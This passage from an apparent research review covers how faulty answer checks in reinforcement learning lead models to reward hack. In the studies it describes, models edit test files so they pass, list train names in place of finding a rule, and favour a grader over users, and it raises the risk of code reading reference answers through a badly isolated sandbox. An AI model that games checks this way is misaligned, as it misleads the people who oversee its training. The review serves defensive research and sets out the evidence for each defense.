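Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the true advantages, computed with the exact check, of all responses that contain a given phrase. They then trained models with different three-word phrases as the trigger. "To the result" and "reason step by" each appeared in about 12% of OLMo3's initial responses. The model trained with "to the result", which was more common in correct responses, reached 68%. The model trained with "reason step by", which was more common in wrong ones, ended at 2% and repeated its instructions over and over.

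An error's effect also depends on how the model behaves before training. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so wrongly accepting that keyword did it no harm. The same error harmed the base models, except when the check accepted the keyword only half the time.

With a working interpreter, the "python" error would probably do much less harm. Python adds decimals reliably, so responses with code would tend to be correct. The check would still be wrong, but it would reward a habit that is useful for this task.

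### How reward can rise while accuracy falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) set the reward to 1 if the check accepts a response and 0 otherwise. They define a hack as a wrong response that the check accepts. They assume that the check accepts every correct response, so any loss of accuracy must come from rewarding wrong ones.

Let p be the share of responses that the check accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is p, while true accuracy is p(1 − q). For a small update that changes p by Δp and q by Δq, accuracy falls if

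*p × Δq > (1 − q) × Δp*

Suppose the check accepts 60% of responses and a quarter of those are wrong, so 45% of all responses are correct. A training update then raises the acceptance rate to 61% and the share of accepted responses that are wrong to 27%. The higher acceptance rate adds about 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, but the higher error rate removes about 1.2, so accuracy falls by about half a point even though the reward rises.

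Whether q grows depends on which responses an update makes more likely. In the simplest case, a model chooses among one right answer, one wrong answer that the check accepts, and one that it rejects, with a separate score for each. The condition that Moya and colleagues derive for q to grow then becomes

*2q − 1 > 0*

A wrong answer that the check accepts therefore becomes more common relative to the right answer only if the model already gives it more often. A model that starts with 30% right answers and 10% accepted wrong ones improves. For a model that starts with 10% right answers and 30% accepted wrong ones, calculated accuracy rises to about 13% and then falls, while the reward keeps increasing. Accuracy can therefore rise early in training even when the check is unsafe.

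In a real network, the same parameters affect many responses, so an update that favors right answers can also favor wrong answers that the checker accepts. This changes the threshold. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, these wrong answers started as only 30% of accepted responses, but their share still grew.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. The model had first been trained on a mixture of examples, of which 30% were correct and 30% were wrong but would pass the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its responses to new problems passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

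Another of their results is that a monitor that sees only the training record cannot detect such a failure. If a check accepts the same answer in two cases, one where the answer is right and one where it is wrong, the rewards are identical, and so are the resulting probabilities and gradients. Detecting the error requires separate information about correctness, such as a stronger check or a person reading the solutions.

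### One wrong answer on 64 problems

A check's errors can also affect training differently depending on whether they are alike. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network, with about 100,000 parameters, on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. The network could answer only with one of the 100 strings from 00 to 99. For each problem, the check accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the false-positive rate the same.

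A short calculation shows why sharing matters. Let V be the average reward and u the share of problems on which the check accepts a particular wrong answer. Before any division by the standard deviation, that answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the check accepts it and −V where the check rejects it. If the model gives it equally often on every problem, its average advantage is

*u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V*

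When the average reward is 0.5, a wrong answer that the checker accepts on 60% of problems has an average advantage of +0.1, while one accepted on 10% has an average advantage of −0.4. Because the problems share one network, each rejection also makes the answer less likely on other problems. As the average reward rises during training, it exceeds the acceptance rates of more wrong answers, and their average advantage becomes negative. This never happens to a wrong answer that the checker accepts on every problem.

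The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. After training, this share was 2.5% when each wrong answer was rewarded on only one problem and 16.0% when the same wrong answer was rewarded on all 64. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. Results in the second case varied widely, and five of the ten runs ended below the starting 12.8%. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO, where the wrong share fell by 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second.

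Li and colleagues also gave each problem its own copy of the network, which removed the effect of sharing. The formula leaves out other ways problems influence one another, and they warn that it does not predict the exact point at which an error starts to grow. A contest answer is also much more complicated than a two-digit string. Still, the calculation fits the 2025 case in which a brace fooled the fine-tuned check, since that trick could work on any problem. A wrong reference answer to a single geometry problem would not give the model a method it could use on others.

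### Why weak tests did little harm in one coding study

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in a public set of programming tasks. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five runs each. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task.

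The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the two copies differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks scored with the larger set. The statistical upper bound on the loss from weak tests was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had chosen in advance.

About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger tests, and this share did not grow. A closer audit found that 47.6% of the programs that failed were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faults in the larger tests. The untrained model already produced many of the same wrong outputs, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to make more of them. The share also did not grow in two other model families over 800 steps, although a moderate increase in one of them could have gone undetected.

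This is partly because GRPO gives a right program and a wrong one in the same group the same advantage if both pass, so nothing directly favors the wrong one. The mistakes also differed from task to task. On the task with the most mistakes, all 55 truly wrong programs were distinct. Li and colleagues suggest that such task-specific errors correspond to the low end of their experiment, though they have not tested this on Zhang's models.

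### Shortcuts that work on every problem

In a logic task, by contrast, the same exploit worked on every problem. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave a model descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual check tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

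The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that differed only in the check used to reward their answers. The stricter check renamed the trains and cars before testing an answer, so a rule about red cars still passed but a list of the old names failed. For the copy trained with the usual check, the reward and the stricter check's score diverged at about step 250, and the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 after 500 steps. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the stricter check.

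More training can lead a model to use such shortcuts. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 never used them on 1,000 test problems. OLMo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning in the same setup, used them on 13.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a Countdown puzzle, the kind of task that Xu and Wang used, as a solution file and a test file, and lets it edit either one. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, so the model can earn it by changing the test. A separate program records whether the model solved the original puzzle.

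Khalifa and colleagues found that only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning began with no training on worked examples first. They then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept every example that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, was cheating in 96% of its responses by the end of reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same examples and almost never cheated.

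Filtering worked examples by whether they pass a check can keep the ones that teach a model to exploit the check. The model can then cheat on other tasks too. On a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that a language model judged to be cheating rose from 3% to 38%.

These results differ from Zhang's in at least two ways. First, listing names or changing the test works on every problem, whereas a particular faulty program passes only one weak set of tests. Second, the models that learned to cheat could already produce the shortcut or picked it up from examples. The studies also differ in model size, task and length of training, so they do not show how much each factor contributed.

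### What a Python interpreter adds

None of these training experiments had a model alternate between reasoning and running Python to solve mathematics problems. The arithmetic models worked in text, and the coding models wrote programs as their answers. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found no training studies of the checks for tool-using agents. We therefore have to partly infer how an interpreter affects a model's gaming of the answer check.

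An interpreter can make guesses succeed more often by ruling out most candidates. Suppose a program narrows AIME's 1,000 possible answers to 20 that meet some necessary condition, and the model picks one of these at random. Each response then has a 5% chance of being right. A group of 16 responses has a 56% chance of including at least one right answer, compared with 1.6% if the model guesses among all 1,000. If exactly one response is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.87, although it contains no reason to prefer that candidate over the other 19.

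An outcome reward favors such guessing only where the model's other methods succeed less than 5% of the time, so training should replace guessing with a good solution once the model can find one.

A loose check removes much of that limit. Suppose the answer to a problem is a probability of exactly 0.3, and the check accepts anything within 10% of it. A program that simulates 1,000 random trials gives an estimate in that range about 96% of the time, so the model could earn almost the full reward without deriving the answer. An exact check would reject nearly all of these estimates, which is a reason to require exact fractions or whole numbers when a model has an interpreter.

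If the sandbox is badly isolated, a program the model runs in the interpreter might also be able to reach the file or process that holds the reference answer. The model could then copy that answer and pass any check of the final answer, however strict. Detecting the copying would require a record of what the program accessed or an inspection of the solution itself.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives tool-using models data and programming tasks in which they can either do the work or exploit a weakness in the scoring. Most of the 13 models exploited the scoring rarely, if at all. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, did so far more often than DeepSeek-V3, which starts from the same base model. Their training differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. The benchmark also tests finished models instead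 of training them, and its tasks are not contest mathematics.

### Training that favors the grader

A model might learn to do whatever it believes earns the reward, which is more general than learning a particular trick. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

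If a model behaves this way, fixing one error in a check may not be enough, because the model could look for another. But the experiment set up an explicit conflict between the grader and the user, and the model was told what the grader would reward. In ordinary mathematics training, a model has to infer this from its rewards, and the grader usually rewards the right answer, which is also what the user wants. The result is evidence about a tendency that reinforcement learning can strengthen, but it does not show that models trained with Python on mathematics have it.

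### Which defenses have evidence behind them

The defenses differ in how much they need to know about correctness and in whether anyone has tested them during training.

| Defense | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter check on every response (Helff and colleagues) | Logic | Gap between the two checks stayed near zero |
| Larger test set on every response (Zhang) | Coding | No inflated reward; 0.2 points better on new tasks |
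| Exact check on every tenth step (Egashira and colleagues) | Decimal sums | Mostly prevented plateaus but not the "python" collapse |
| Exact check on every second step (Egashira and colleagues) | Decimal sums | Prevented the collapse |
| Audit of a quarter of accepted responses (Moya and colleagues) | Digit replacement | 95.2% correct, compared with 2.2% without audits |
| Cheating examples removed before the cold start (Khalifa and colleagues) | Countdown | Almost no cheating; about 78% of puzzles solved |
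| Less access to evaluation files and tools (Thaman) | Tool-use tasks | Far fewer shortcuts, same task success; not tested in training |

The evidence most directly supports using a stricter check, since two of these experiments changed only the check. However, a stricter check has to be available and affordable. Running it on only a sample of responses costs less, and a training reward that rises while the stricter score does not is a warning sign. Huang and colleagues detected the brace trick this way, using GPT-4o as the second check.

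Audits can help correct training as well as detect errors. Moya and colleagues used the audited labels to make accepted wrong responses less likely. They removed the part of this correction that would have changed how fast overall acceptance was growing, so that correct responses gained the probability that wrong ones lost. However, they planted the error and used exact labels, whereas real audits of long mathematical solutions would contain mistakes.

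Researchers can find some weaknesses in a check before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On tasks where this happened, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the check with many generated inputs before training. Neither method is guaranteed to find a trick that appears only after training has changed the model.

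The number of errors a repair removes is a poor measure of how much it helps. Li and colleagues started from a check that accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, plus a second wrong answer that varied by problem. Making the check reject the shared answer left the model 98.7% accurate, while making it reject the varying answers left the model 90.9% accurate, although both repairs removed the same number of errors. With a larger learning rate, the accuracy gap was 38 points. The reward from the check ended at 97.3% or higher in all these runs, so researchers could not have used it to tell which repair was better. Auditors of a mathematics check should therefore look first for wrong answers that pass on many problems, such as stray symbols, empty boxes or rounded decimals.

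Changing the prompt is less reliable. When Khalifa and colleagues told the model not to modify the tests, it cheated less but also solved fewer puzzles, about 40% with a mild instruction and none with a strict one. The model kept learning when they instead reduced the reward for detected cheating. In the same environment, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) added a learned reward for resembling human solutions. The model cheated very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the human solutions were cheats.

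Isolation is a basic precaution for mathematics with Python, even without a training experiment to measure its benefit. The model's code should not be able to reach the reference answer or the answer check through any file, process or network service. The sandbox should also start clean for each response, so that one attempt cannot leave an answer behind for the next.
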